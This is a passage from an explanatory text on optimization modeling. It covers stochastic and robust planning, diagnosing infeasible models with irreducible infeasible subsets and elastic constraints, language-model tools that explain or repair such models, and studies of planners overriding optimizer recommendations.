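| Plan | Acres of wheat, corn, beets | Good year | Normal year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast every year | Changes each year | $167,667 | $118,600 | $59,950 | $115,406 |
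| Stochastic program | 170, 80, 250 | $167,000 | $109,350 | $48,820 | $108,390 |
| Optimal for average yields | 120, 80, 300 | $148,000 | $118,600 | $55,120 | $107,240 |
| Best worst case | 100, 25, 375 | $113,250 | $86,600 | $59,950 | $86,600 |

Under the plan for average yields, the farmer plants just enough beets to fill the quota in a normal year, so in a good year he sells 1,200 tons at the low price. Under the stochastic program's plan, he plants 250 acres of beets, 50 fewer, which fill the quota exactly in a good year and fall short of it otherwise. Only a forecast of a good year would recommend that area, but it is the best compromise among the three kinds of year.

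The $1,150 difference between the two averages is the value of the stochastic solution, the gain from modeling the variation instead of planning for the average. The $7,016 difference between the first two rows is the value of perfect information, the most the farmer should pay each year for a perfect forecast before planting.

The stochastic plan is less cautious than the average-yield plan. It earns less in both normal and bad years, and its whole advantage comes from good years, when it earns $19,000 more. A farmer who would lose the farm after a bad year might prefer the last plan, which earns $11,130 more than the stochastic plan in that year but $21,790 less on average. The solver can find either plan once the farmer has decided whether average earnings or earnings in a bad year matter more.

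The probabilities are a judgment too. If half of all years are bad and the rest are split evenly between good and normal, the plan for average yields earns about $713 a year more on average than the stochastic plan in the table.

### Choosing and discarding scenarios

Three scenarios describe the farmer's yields only roughly. If each crop's yield can instead take any value within 20% of normal with equal likelihood, the best plan changes to about 136 acres of wheat, 85 of corn and 279 of beets. The average yields and ranges are the same in both versions, so the change comes from how yields are spread within those ranges. The average profit here doesn't depend on whether wheat and beets have bad years together, because the farmer buys and sells each crop separately and total profit is the sum across crops. It would matter to a farmer who worries about the worst year, when all three crops could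 do badly together.

When uncertain quantities vary independently, the number of scenarios quickly becomes too large. Ten products with low, medium or high demand have 59,049 combinations, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. Each scenario needs its own copy of the decisions made after demand is known. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) observe that stochastic programs often become huge and extremely hard to solve, and that people may not know enough about the uncertainty to formulate them. They find robust models simpler, but warn that the resulting plans can be very expensive and that sometimes no plan meets the constraints in every case the model covers.

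Modelers therefore generate a manageable number of scenarios. They may draw past weeks at random, add past forecast errors to the current forecast, simulate from a fitted distribution, or construct a few cases with the right averages, spreads and correlations. If they sample, they should solve the problem again with other samples to see whether the plan changes. If it changes a lot, it probably reflects which scenarios happened to be drawn.

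Scenario reduction starts from a long list and shortens it. A common method removes the scenario that is cheapest to lose, where the cost is its probability times its distance from the nearest one that remains, and adds its probability to that neighbor. Suppose the workshop has records of stool demand for 100 weeks:

| Stools demanded | Weeks | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a flood closed the road) | 1 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 |
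| 20 | 19 | 0.19 × 18 = 3.42 |
| 38 | 20 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 42 | 20 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.20 × 18 = 3.6 |

The method removes the flood first, which is sensible for planning ordinary production. But if the owner is deciding how much cash to keep in reserve, the flood may be the most important week on the list. The method measures distance in stools, which doesn't show which weeks could ruin the business. The modeler has to mark such scenarios as ones to keep, or measure distance by their effect on the plan.

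### Sets of probability distributions

Distributionally robust optimization is for people who have some idea of the probabilities but don't fully trust them. Its uncertainty set contains probability distributions, usually all those within a certain distance, called the radius, of the one estimated from the data. The goal is to find the plan with the best worst-case average result across these distributions.

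For the farmer, the radius could be the amount of probability that can shift from one kind of year to another. With a radius of ten percentage points, the least favorable distribution shifts that much probability from good years to bad ones. The stochastic plan would then average $96,572 instead of $108,390. The best plan for this radius is 100 acres of wheat, 100 of corn and 300 of beets. It averages at least $98,080 under any distribution in the set.

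With a radius of zero, the method is ordinary stochastic programming. With a radius large enough to allow for every year being bad, it gives the plan with the best worst case. For the farmer, the stochastic plan stays optimal up to a radius of about 4.5 percentage points. Someone therefore has to decide whether the chance of a bad year could be as high as 43% or only 36%, and a few decades of harvests are too few to tell.

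Many researchers measure the radius by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. Moving a little probability to slightly lower yields therefore adds less to the distance than moving the same amount to a total crop failure. Using this distance also lets the set include outcomes that have never occurred. Even if the workshop discarded its flood week, a set with a radius of 0.2 would still contain a distribution with a 1% chance of selling nothing. Analysts often try several radii on held-back data and keep the one that performs best, which works if the future resembles those data.

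### Learning the set from data

A plan can look excellent on the data used to choose it but do worse on new data, partly because of the optimizer's curse. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports a portfolio test that compared a stochastic model with three robust ones. Randomly changing every recorded return by up to 1% raised the stochastic portfolios' probability of a loss by as much as 5–6%. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust approach always did better than the stochastic one. Only one of the robust models was almost unaffected. A plan that withstands the uncertainty in one uncertainty set won't necessarily withstand other kinds of error.

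Recent methods let data determine more of the set. Many use conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a company has a forecasting model and 99 past cases that it did not use to build the model. It measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome in each case and takes the 95th smallest. A set that extends that far around the next forecast will contain the next outcome with at least 95% probability if the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order.

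A set that contains the outcome 95% of the time is often larger than the decision requires, because a plan built for a smaller set can also withstand many outcomes outside it. In the contractor's case, suppose four prices rise by 2 and two fall by 2. This outcome lies outside the budget of three, but the parts cost 104, less than the 106 set aside.

*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to shrink the set. The task is to schedule reserve generating capacity 15 minutes ahead, when wind and solar output is uncertain and the power lines have limited capacity. A neural network first learns the shape of the set from past weather and output. The method then adjusts the set's size on separate data until the resulting schedules satisfy their constraints as often as the operator has asked. On two test grids, the schedules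 came within about three percentage points of that target. Sets sized to contain the outcome overshot it by more than 11 points, which gave extra reliability that an operator might welcome but raised operating costs.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, also adapt the shape to the decision. Their method searches for the flat-sided set that gives the lowest worst-case loss while containing enough of the past outcomes. Of two sets that contain equally many outcomes, it selects the one that extends less far toward high-loss outcomes. Because such a search tends to fit its own data too closely and find a set that is too small for new cases, Chen and colleagues set the final size on fresh data, which restores the guarantee. *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization* (2025) extends this kind of training to energy problems with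 recourse, where the operator can adjust the plan later.

A person still has to choose the target for these methods. A grid operator that makes a new schedule every 15 minutes can observe the effects of a 5% failure rate over a month and revise the target. A city that builds one flood barrier gets a single outcome, so the people living behind it can't judge a 5% risk of failure from repeated experience.

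The amount of data also limits which targets are possible. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, the conformal method cannot give a 95% guarantee for any bounded set. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 cases, far more than a farmer with one harvest a year can collect. For dangers that rare, the modeler has to ask people what could go wrong and how bad it would be.

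## Finding errors from infeasibility and odd solutions

The first sign of a mistake in a model is often that the solver finds no feasible solution. In a large model, any of thousands of constraints could be responsible. Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991), in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs*, gave modelers a way to narrow the search. By then, they wrote, the bottleneck in linear programming had shifted from solving models to formulating large ones correctly.

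DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a conflict small enough to follow by hand. It arose at a large manufacturer, which DeJans does not name, where dozens of planners coordinated production by emailing spreadsheets. In one meeting, a product-line planner said the plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product. A manufacturing planner added that no product could exceed 40% of the plant's output, and a capacity planner that the plant could make at most 1,000 units. With x as the output of the popular product and T as total output, they had asked for:

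```
x ≥ 600        (product minimum)
x ≤ 0.4 T      (mix limit)
T ≤ 1,000      (capacity)
```

In the spreadsheets, somebody had always gotten around this conflict by adjusting a forecast or pressuring a supplier. The solver received all three constraints at once and reported the model as infeasible.

### A certificate of infeasibility

To prove that no plan exists, multiply the capacity constraint by 0.4, which gives 0.4T ≤ 400, and add the mix limit. The result is x ≤ 400, which contradicts x ≥ 600. Farkas's lemma guarantees that every infeasible set of linear constraints has a proof like this. If all the constraints have the form Ax ≤ b, exactly one of these statements is true:

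```
A x ≤ b                  for some x
yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0      for some y ≥ 0
```

The numbers in y are the multipliers, here 1, 1 and 0.4. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them makes the left sides cancel and the right sides sum to −600 + 0 + 400 = −200, so the constraints together imply 0 ≤ −200. Anyone can check such a certificate by addition, just as the multipliers 10 and 10 confirmed the workshop's first optimum.

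The lemma does not cover whole-number requirements. If a variable must be a whole number between ⅓ and ⅔, the problem is infeasible, but no combination of the two limits produces a contradiction because fractional values can satisfy both.

### The deletion filter

When a model is infeasible, the modeler wants to know which constraints to look at, preferably as few as possible. An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that conflict, but stop conflicting if any one of them is removed. Chinneck and Dravnieks's deletion filter finds an IIS by testing each constraint in turn.

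Suppose the plant also has a supplier contract requiring total output of at least 300 units. This requirement causes no trouble, but the modeler doesn't know that yet.

| Constraint taken out | Are the others feasible? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, T ≥ 300 | No | Discards the contract |
| Product minimum | Yes, for example 400 units out of 1,000 | Puts the minimum back |
| Mix limit | Yes, for example 600 out of 1,000 | Puts the mix limit back |
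| Capacity | Yes, for example 600 out of 1,500 | Puts the capacity limit back |

The filter returns the minimum, the mix limit and the capacity. It discards a constraint if the remaining ones still conflict without it, and keeps it otherwise. Discarding more constraints later cannot make a feasible set infeasible, so every constraint the filter keeps is necessary to the conflict.

A model can contain several conflicts, but the filter returns only one IIS. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) explains that the order of testing determines which one. If the contract required 1,200 units, it would conflict with the capacity limit regardless of the other constraints. The filter would still test the contract first and discard it, because the other three constraints conflict without it. If the planners then lowered the product minimum to 400, the model would remain infeasible,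 and they would need a second run to find the contract's conflict with capacity. If they raised capacity to 1,500 instead, they would resolve both conflicts without learning about the second.

For a linear program, the filter usually takes a small fraction of the time the solver needed to detect the infeasibility, because each test differs only slightly from the one before. For an integer program, the filter can be very slow, because each test may require a whole branch-and-bound tree.

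Even an irreducible set can be hard to read. Chinneck shows one from a network model with 22 equations and five limits on individual flows. Adding the equations cancels most of the flows and leaves only the requirement that four of them total at least 60,342, but the limits on those four add up to only 53,886. An analyst can understand this conflict in a moment but would struggle to see it in the 22 equations.

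### Letting a constraint bend at a price

An IIS doesn't show which of its constraints to change. At the manufacturer, any two of the three constraints could be met if the third was relaxed. DeJans had the solver report the conflict so that no colleague would have to call another unreasonable. The product-line planner eventually said that the minimum of 600 might be flexible if customers could wait until the following month for some of their orders.

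The modeler can work out how far the minimum would have to bend by making it elastic, which means allowing the plan to violate it at a price. A new variable s measures the shortfall, and the objective loses p for each unit of it:

```
maximize     profit − p s
subject to   x + s ≥ 600
             x ≤ 0.4 T
             T ≤ 1,000
             s ≥ 0
```

The other constraints limit x to 400, so s must be at least 200. If p is high enough to make the popular product worth producing up to that limit, the shortfall is exactly 200.

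Raising capacity would also work, but the plant would then have to make 1,500 units, 500 more than it can now. Suppose the penalty is 40 for each unit of shortfall and 10 for each unit of extra capacity. Counting only these penalties, the shortfall totals 8,000 and the expansion 5,000, so the optimal solution is to expand. If both penalties were 10 per unit, the shortfall would total only 2,000, and accepting it would be optimal. A modeler who sets equal penalties for all violations, for lack of better figures, therefore still favors one planner over another.

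DeJans put a price on every constraint that the planners insisted on protecting. Some were obsolete. One supply planner spent 45 minutes honoring a supplier minimum that had expired two quarters earlier, because of a bad experience in the past. The deletion filter won't find an obsolete constraint that the model can satisfy, but its price may lead someone to question it. One procurement manager learned that a minimum purchase negotiated three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon.

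The planners then objected to the first optimal plan because it included an awkward changeover and relied on a volatile supplier to increase output smoothly. DeJans had the model return several plans with nearly the same profit. The third-best gave up 0.3% of the margin and avoided the changeover. To maximize profit, the model also changed production more sharply from month to month than any plant could follow. The planners had always smoothed production by hand and considered it common sense, so nobody had listed it as an objective. The revised model first maximized profit and then found the steadiest plan among those that earned almost as much.

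DeJans reports that over two years the system let the company make more than 40,000 additional units a year and raised profit by nearly $400 million, while planning cycles shrank from weeks to hours. These figures are approximate and come from someone who worked on the system, and there was no comparable plant still using spreadsheets to measure them against. But the solver clearly wasn't what had held the company back, since the first prototype took a few weeks to build and a minute or two to solve.

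### Dantzig's diet

The planners objected to feasible plans, and many errors are found only through such objections. George Dantzig gave a well-known example in *The Diet Problem* (Interfaces, 1990), where he recalled planning his own meals by linear programming in the early 1950s. His doctor had told him to lose weight. Dantzig wanted to feel full on few calories, so he maximized the weight of his food minus the weight of the water in it, subject to nutritional requirements and a limit on calories. He told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever the computer recommended.

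The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar because Dantzig's data gave vinegar's water content as zero, so all of its weight counted toward fullness. He removed vinegar and ran the model again. The new solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day because the nutritional requirements of the time set no upper limit on salt. After trying a few cubes in hot water, he limited himself to three a day, and by his account this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. The next solution contained two pounds of bran a day, and when he limited bran, the model replaced it with blackstrap molasses. Anne finally planned the diet herself, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

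The vinegar came from a wrong number and the bouillon from a missing limit. Both errors were conspicuous because the solver picks whatever seems most advantageous and uses as much of it as the constraints allow. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which a depot is more likely to be chosen if its cost is underestimated.

If Dantzig's table had instead overstated the calories in cabbage, the solver would have left cabbage out, and he would have had no reason to check the figure.

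### Unbounded models and the case for limits

If the calorie limit had also been missing, the solver could have added food indefinitely and would have reported the model as unbounded. Chinneck describes how to trace the cause with the same tools used for infeasibility. Every linear program has a companion program, its dual, whose variables are the shadow prices. The tools apply because the dual of an unbounded program is infeasible.

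Suppose the workshop adds benches that earn 25 each, but someone forgets to enter the hours they take. With u as the price of a machine hour and v as the price of a finishing hour, the dual requires each product's hours to be worth at least its profit:

```
tables     2u + v ≥ 30
stools      u + v ≥ 20
benches         0 ≥ 25
```

The last line is an IIS by itself, so the modeler knows to look at the benches.

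Brown and Rosenthal (2008), in *Optimization Tradecraft*, recommend giving every variable a limit to prevent unboundedness. They draw on several decades and hundreds of projects, mainly for the military and industry. One test is to ask how many cars a company could build with all the steel the world produced that year. If the model's data give 2.1 cars, or 10 trillion, either the figure for steel per car is wrong or the constraint has no effect. A solver can calculate such limits automatically, but it won't detect when they are implausible.

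Limits can hide the error that made a model unbounded, though. If the workshop's owner caps benches at 1,000 as a precaution, the solver returns a plan for 1,000 benches instead of reporting an unbounded model. Modelers who add such limits should therefore check which variables have reached them.

### Reading prices and violations

Shadow prices can reveal an error even when the plan looks reasonable. The workshop's first model valued an extra finishing hour at 10, which a foreman who often sends the finishers home early might question. Brown and Rosenthal advise writing out the whole dual and explaining what it means. If this can't be done, they say, the original model needs more work.

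Brown and Rosenthal are much less enthusiastic about using these prices to predict what will happen when the data change, and call classical sensitivity analysis "bunk". A shadow price applies to only one change at a time and only within a certain range. In the corrected workshop model, each of the first 20 extra machine hours is worth 15. After that, finishing hours also run short, and the value falls to 10. They suggest changing the data and solving again, since solvers can now answer most questions quickly.

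Brown and Rosenthal also recommend making constraints elastic, so that the solver can violate them at a penalty, because "there is no such thing as an infinitely valuable constraint". The penalty caps the constraint's shadow price, since the solver will violate the constraint if satisfying it would worsen the objective by more than the penalty. A manager can sometimes resolve the violation by phoning a supplier, an option that isn't in the model. When executives issue orders as constraints, the model is usually infeasible. In such cases Brown and Rosenthal first optimize one goal alone, then require perhaps 90% of the best value while pursuing the others.

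An elastic model always returns a plan, so its users have to read the list of violations as carefully as the plan. If the penalty for breaking a safety rule is too low, the solver may report a plan as optimal even though it breaks the rule every week.

### Keeping revisions close to the old plan

A tiny change in the data can drastically change the optimal plan, which makes errors harder to recognize. Suppose the workshop earns 30 on a table and 14.9 on a stool. The best plan is 50 tables and no stools, worth 1,500. If the profit on a stool rises to 15.1, the best plan becomes 30 tables and 40 stools, worth 1,504. The owner would have to reorganize the whole week to gain 4, and might well suspect a mistake.

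Brown and Rosenthal call their remedy persistence. The model receives the previous plan as data, along with constraints that limit how far the new one may depart from it. For yes-or-no decisions, the modeler can simply count the changes. Suppose the company has opened depots 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, and z_j is 1 if depot j is open in the new plan. To allow at most one change, the constraint is:

```
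(1 − z_1) + (1 − z_2) + z_3 + z_4 ≤ 1
```

Persistence also makes a new plan easier to check. If the plan differs from the old one in a single depot, the planner can ask what caused that change, but if it differs everywhere, there is no obvious place to start. But persistence can also preserve a mistake in the old plan.

Brown and Rosenthal want model reports to look like the ones planners already use. If planners work from a bar chart of jobs, the model should produce the same kind of chart, so that they can spot an odd schedule at a glance. Brown and Rosenthal base this advice on experience rather than measurement, and they warn that their view may be distorted because former students mostly call them when something has gone wrong.

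### What inspection misses

A missing constraint cannot make a model infeasible, because leaving one out only allows more plans. An IIS can therefore expose a rule that is wrong, too strict or in conflict with another, but not one that was left out. The modeler has to find a missing rule by noticing something strange in the solution, as Dantzig did with the bouillon cubes.

Whether a solution looks strange depends on who is looking. Anyone can tell that 500 gallons of vinegar is wrong, but only a sales clerk would object to 60 stools. If the order book showed a limit of 40 and someone typed 43, even the clerk might miss the error. Familiarity can also mislead, as it misled the supply planner who honored the expired contract.

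Language models that write their own formulations face the same limit when they use the solver's error messages to correct themselves. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that this method addresses only coding errors, which account for 21–31% of failures.

### Explaining conflicts in plain language

Solvers have included tools for finding an IIS since the 1990s, but most people who depend on a model cannot understand the result. In 1997 Chinneck wrote in *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis* that algorithms could isolate a conflict, but that explaining it was a job for people or "artificially intelligent assistants". Harvey Greenberg, who developed the diagnostic system ANALYZE in the 1980s, had already hoped for a system that would answer questions in ordinary language.

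*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) introduced OptiChat, which helps users understand and fix infeasible models. The solver computes the irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), and GPT-4 explains it and suggests which numbers to change. GPT-4's instructions distinguish between numbers people can change, such as the capacity of a storage tank, and those they can't, such as the hours in a day. Once the user agrees, the solver calculates the smallest changes that make the model feasible.

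Eight people with no experience troubleshooting optimization models and seven with experience tried OptiChat on infeasible versions of published models. The inexperienced group reported fixing 88% of its cases, and the experienced group 97%. No comparison group worked on the same cases without OptiChat, and the researchers created the conflicts themselves by changing a number or adding a constraint.

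A later version also answers questions about feasible plans. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, tested it on 172 questions about 24 models. With either GPT-4.1 or o3, it answered 89.7% of the questions about infeasibility correctly, using functions that the researchers had written in advance to operate the solver. When the language models had to write that code themselves, accuracy fell to 0% for GPT-4.1 and 33.3% for o3. OptiChat described and diagnosed an infeasible model in less than a minute, while experts most often reported taking 23 to 55 minutes. However, the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if OptiChat called the right function with the right inputs, and they did not test whether a factory manager would have known what to do next.

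*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) uses an IIS to explain why a system recommended one plan rather than another. Suppose a student asks why a six-semester degree plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The system adds the student's request as a constraint, requires the new plan to be at least as good as the recommended one, and finds the conflict, which in this case involves eight rules. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn. It requires one of two courses that run only in spring, and both of those require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester, could take either of those courses in semester 6 at the earliest, and the degree would end before Operating Systems Programming ran again.

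The system builds a graph connecting the rules that share variables, and a language model uses it to write the explanation. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that explanations written with the graph included more of the relevant reasons and had fewer errors. An explanation can also expose a mistake in the model. For example, a student reading it might know that the university now offers the operating systems course in spring as well.

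### Automatic repair

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models can both explain and fix infeasible models. A program inserted errors into working supply chain models, for example by overstating demand or setting a capacity far too low. The language models had up to 20 steps to request an IIS, change the constraints and solve again.

On 284 test problems, 22 general-purpose models restored feasibility 27.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with repairs that were both feasible and operationally sensible in 42.2% of cases. A pair of much smaller models that Ao and colleagues trained for the task reached 81.7%. The same generator produced the training and test errors, so the small models may do worse on mistakes people make. Newer general-purpose models may do better than those tested.

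Some errors were hard to fix because the IIS was misleading. When the program overstated demand, the general-purpose models fixed at most 7% of cases. The IIS combined capacity limits with many of the constraints that pass orders up the supply chain. Raising those limits could resolve the conflict but would leave demand overstated.

Ao and colleagues also found that about one in four feasible repairs made no operational sense. For instance, a repair might raise a capacity limit so far that a factory could order ten times what it can physically handle. The average includes three models that mostly failed because they did not follow the required answer format. Among the other 19 models, the share was about 13%. The checks for operational sense came from inventory theory and covered problems such as wild swings in orders, so a company would have to write its own checks for anything specific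 to its business.

In this benchmark, a correct version of every model existed. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a system that builds models from conversations, distinguishes such mistakes from requests that contradict each other. When requests conflict, it recommends telling the user instead of trying again. The manufacturer's requests contradicted each other, since the solver had received exactly what the three planners asked for. A repair program could have made the model feasible by deleting the 40% rule, but that would have changed the company's policy.

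## When planners override the optimizer

The manufacturer's planners raised their objections in meetings while DeJans was still revising the model. Once a model is in regular use, people more often object by changing what it recommends. A planner overrides an optimizer by changing or rejecting its recommendation.

Suppose the workshop still uses its first model, which recommends 20 tables and 60 stools, but every week the foreman makes 30 tables and 40 stools instead. The foreman may know about the sales limit missing from the model, be following an old habit, or earn a bonus on each table. The production records would look the same in all three cases.

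### How a study can separate knowledge from habit

A company that carries out an override never sees what the rejected recommendation would have earned. One solution is to let planners enter overrides as usual but ignore them in some randomly chosen stores. Because the two groups of stores are alike on average, the difference in their profits measures what the overrides were worth.

The other solution is to calculate what the recommendation would have yielded. This is fairly easy for forecasts, because the company can compare both the original and the adjusted figure with sales. If the store ran out of stock, however, sales understate demand and the comparison favors the lower forecast. Prices are harder, because customers see only one price. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of a firm whose salespeople could adjust list prices locally. Centrally optimized prices for each market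 could have raised profits by up to 27%, but that figure depends on an estimate of how customers would have reacted to prices the firm never charged.

### Two experiments with car parts

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a randomized test that Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged weak sellers for removal. Buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The test covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months, during which the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others.

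The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts new to the market, but they lowered profit overall because most parts were mature or in decline.

A new part has no sales history for software to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, so the retailer sees little of the early demand. The parts manufacturers do see it, and the buyers talked to them regularly, so a buyer could informally get a demand figure that the model lacked.

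In a later experiment, merchants adjusted the forecast before the inventory algorithm used it. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that this raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with running the algorithm without their adjustments.

Correcting an input lets the solver adjust the rest of the plan. The workshop's clerk might hear that shops will take 50 stools this week. Adding ten stools to the plan of 30 tables and 40 stools would require 110 machine hours, but the workshop has only 100. Raising the sales limit for stools to 50 and solving again gives 25 tables and 50 stools, which fits within the available hours. The two experiments don't prove that correcting inputs is always better than changing the plan directly, because they also differed in other ways. The buyers in the first one, for example, were deciding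 whether to keep a product at all.

A planner's correction can make forecasts worse even when the planner has information the software lacks. Suppose a forecast is always off by 10, too high half the time and too low the other half, so its average squared error is 100. A planner shifts every forecast by 10. A shift in the right direction removes the error, and a shift in the wrong direction doubles it to 20, which makes the squared error 400. The planner therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the software. A planner who is right 60% of the time does better than chance at guessing the direction but still raises the average squared error to 160.

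Kesavan and colleagues give the general formula in their appendix. With e as the forecast's error and a as the merchant's adjustment, it is:

```
var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a)
```

The adjustments' own variation, var(a), always adds to the variance of the errors. The adjustments reduce that variance overall only if the covariance is negative and more than half as large as var(a). In the experiment, var(a) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the variance of the errors by about 1,768.

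The 20% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the net profit gain from merchants' adjustments, and adjustments to some low-margin products lost money. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, but their changes made no measurable difference to average accuracy there. On new products, their changes cut the average squared error by more than half.

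### Large and small adjustments

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four supply chain companies. At three of them, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

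For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) also sat in on the companies' review meetings. They suggest that a large change takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have good information. Planners seemed to make some of the small changes just to show that they were doing their job. At the food company, planners changed 91% of the software's forecasts.

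Excluding the fourth company, a retailer, planners' adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If planners had made only the downward adjustments, they would have cut it by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame the difference on optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

When the retailer's planners raised the software's forecasts, they often weren't predicting demand. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They were allowing for the cost of running out, just as the workshop's owner should allow for the cost of unsold stools. Judged as forecasts, their upward adjustments looked terrible, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. The planners had a sensible objection to the formulation, but the demand forecast was the wrong place for it. Anyone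 who read 550 as expected demand would have been misled, and nobody had worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

More recent evidence is less favorable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

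### Costs the system ignored

Even without an experiment, a pattern in the overrides can reveal what a model lacks. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. An automated system advised managers how much to order, and the managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. How much they moved depended on factors such as an item's case size relative to its demand and the available shelf space.

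The work of unpacking and shelving goods would explain why the managers' changes varied with case sizes and shelf space better than habit alone would. The system's objective left out this handling cost and the sales that stores could gain by keeping shelves better stocked. Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average stocks.

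In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked, such as that a soft item would squash. In other cases the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly. A set of items may fit in a small box in only one arrangement, and a worker who can't find it has to start again with a larger box.

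The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to larger boxes, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The original objective was mainly to fill boxes, and it did not account for the workers' time or patience.

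### Zara's old pricing rule

Overrides at the fashion retailer Zara looked more like habit. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended clearance prices, and clearance revenue in two countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software more widely but let each country's manager make the final decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that in the 2010 winter sale, managers followed 61.0% of the software's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where franchises did.

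Under the old rule, a manager cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The software maximized revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. For example, if 70 of 100 coats would sell at €40 and all 100 at €25, the higher price brings in €2,800 and the lower one €2,500. The software's median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%. Managers overrode the software more often when the stock looked likely to last longer.

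The managers' incentives don't explain this, because their bonuses rose with revenue. But the study measured how often managers complied and did not estimate the financial effect of each override. The 2008 test is still the best evidence that the recommendations were better.

### What Amazon's drivers knew

Amazon's delivery drivers also often departed from the routes its software computed. In 2021 the company and MIT launched the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which asked entrants to predict the routes that experienced drivers follow rather than find the shortest ones. According to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), entrants trained their programs on 6,112 routes that drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas, and the organizers tested the programs on another 3,072. The organizers received 45 final submissions.

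Drivers know things that a table of travel times between stops doesn't include. Amazon said in its announcement that they know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) adds narrow streets and gas stations.

Finding the fastest route was the easy part. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the approach that won the $100,000 first prize in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. In one second on a laptop, their program found routes that averaged less than half a second longer than the optimum. The drivers' routes were 12.9%, or about 23 minutes, longer than the optimum.

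Those 23 minutes may not have been a mistake. In Merchán and colleagues' data, an average route took 3.6 hours of driving and 4.5 hours of work at the stops, so a program that minimizes only travel time leaves out more than half of the day. With about 148 stops, a driver who saved ten seconds at each by parking in a better place would make up the 23 minutes.

The winners therefore looked for rules that the drivers' routes obeyed and added them as constraints. Their program started from a complete route and made small changes, keeping each one only if it shortened the route without increasing the penalty for broken rules. The penalty test rejected more than 90% of the proposed changes.

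The most important rule concerned zones, the small planning areas into which Amazon divides a city. According to *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), another team's report, drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, and predicting the order of the zones mattered most to the score. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) applies inverse optimization to the same data to learn readable rules about zones. It predicts new routes better with these rules than by learning travel costs alone.

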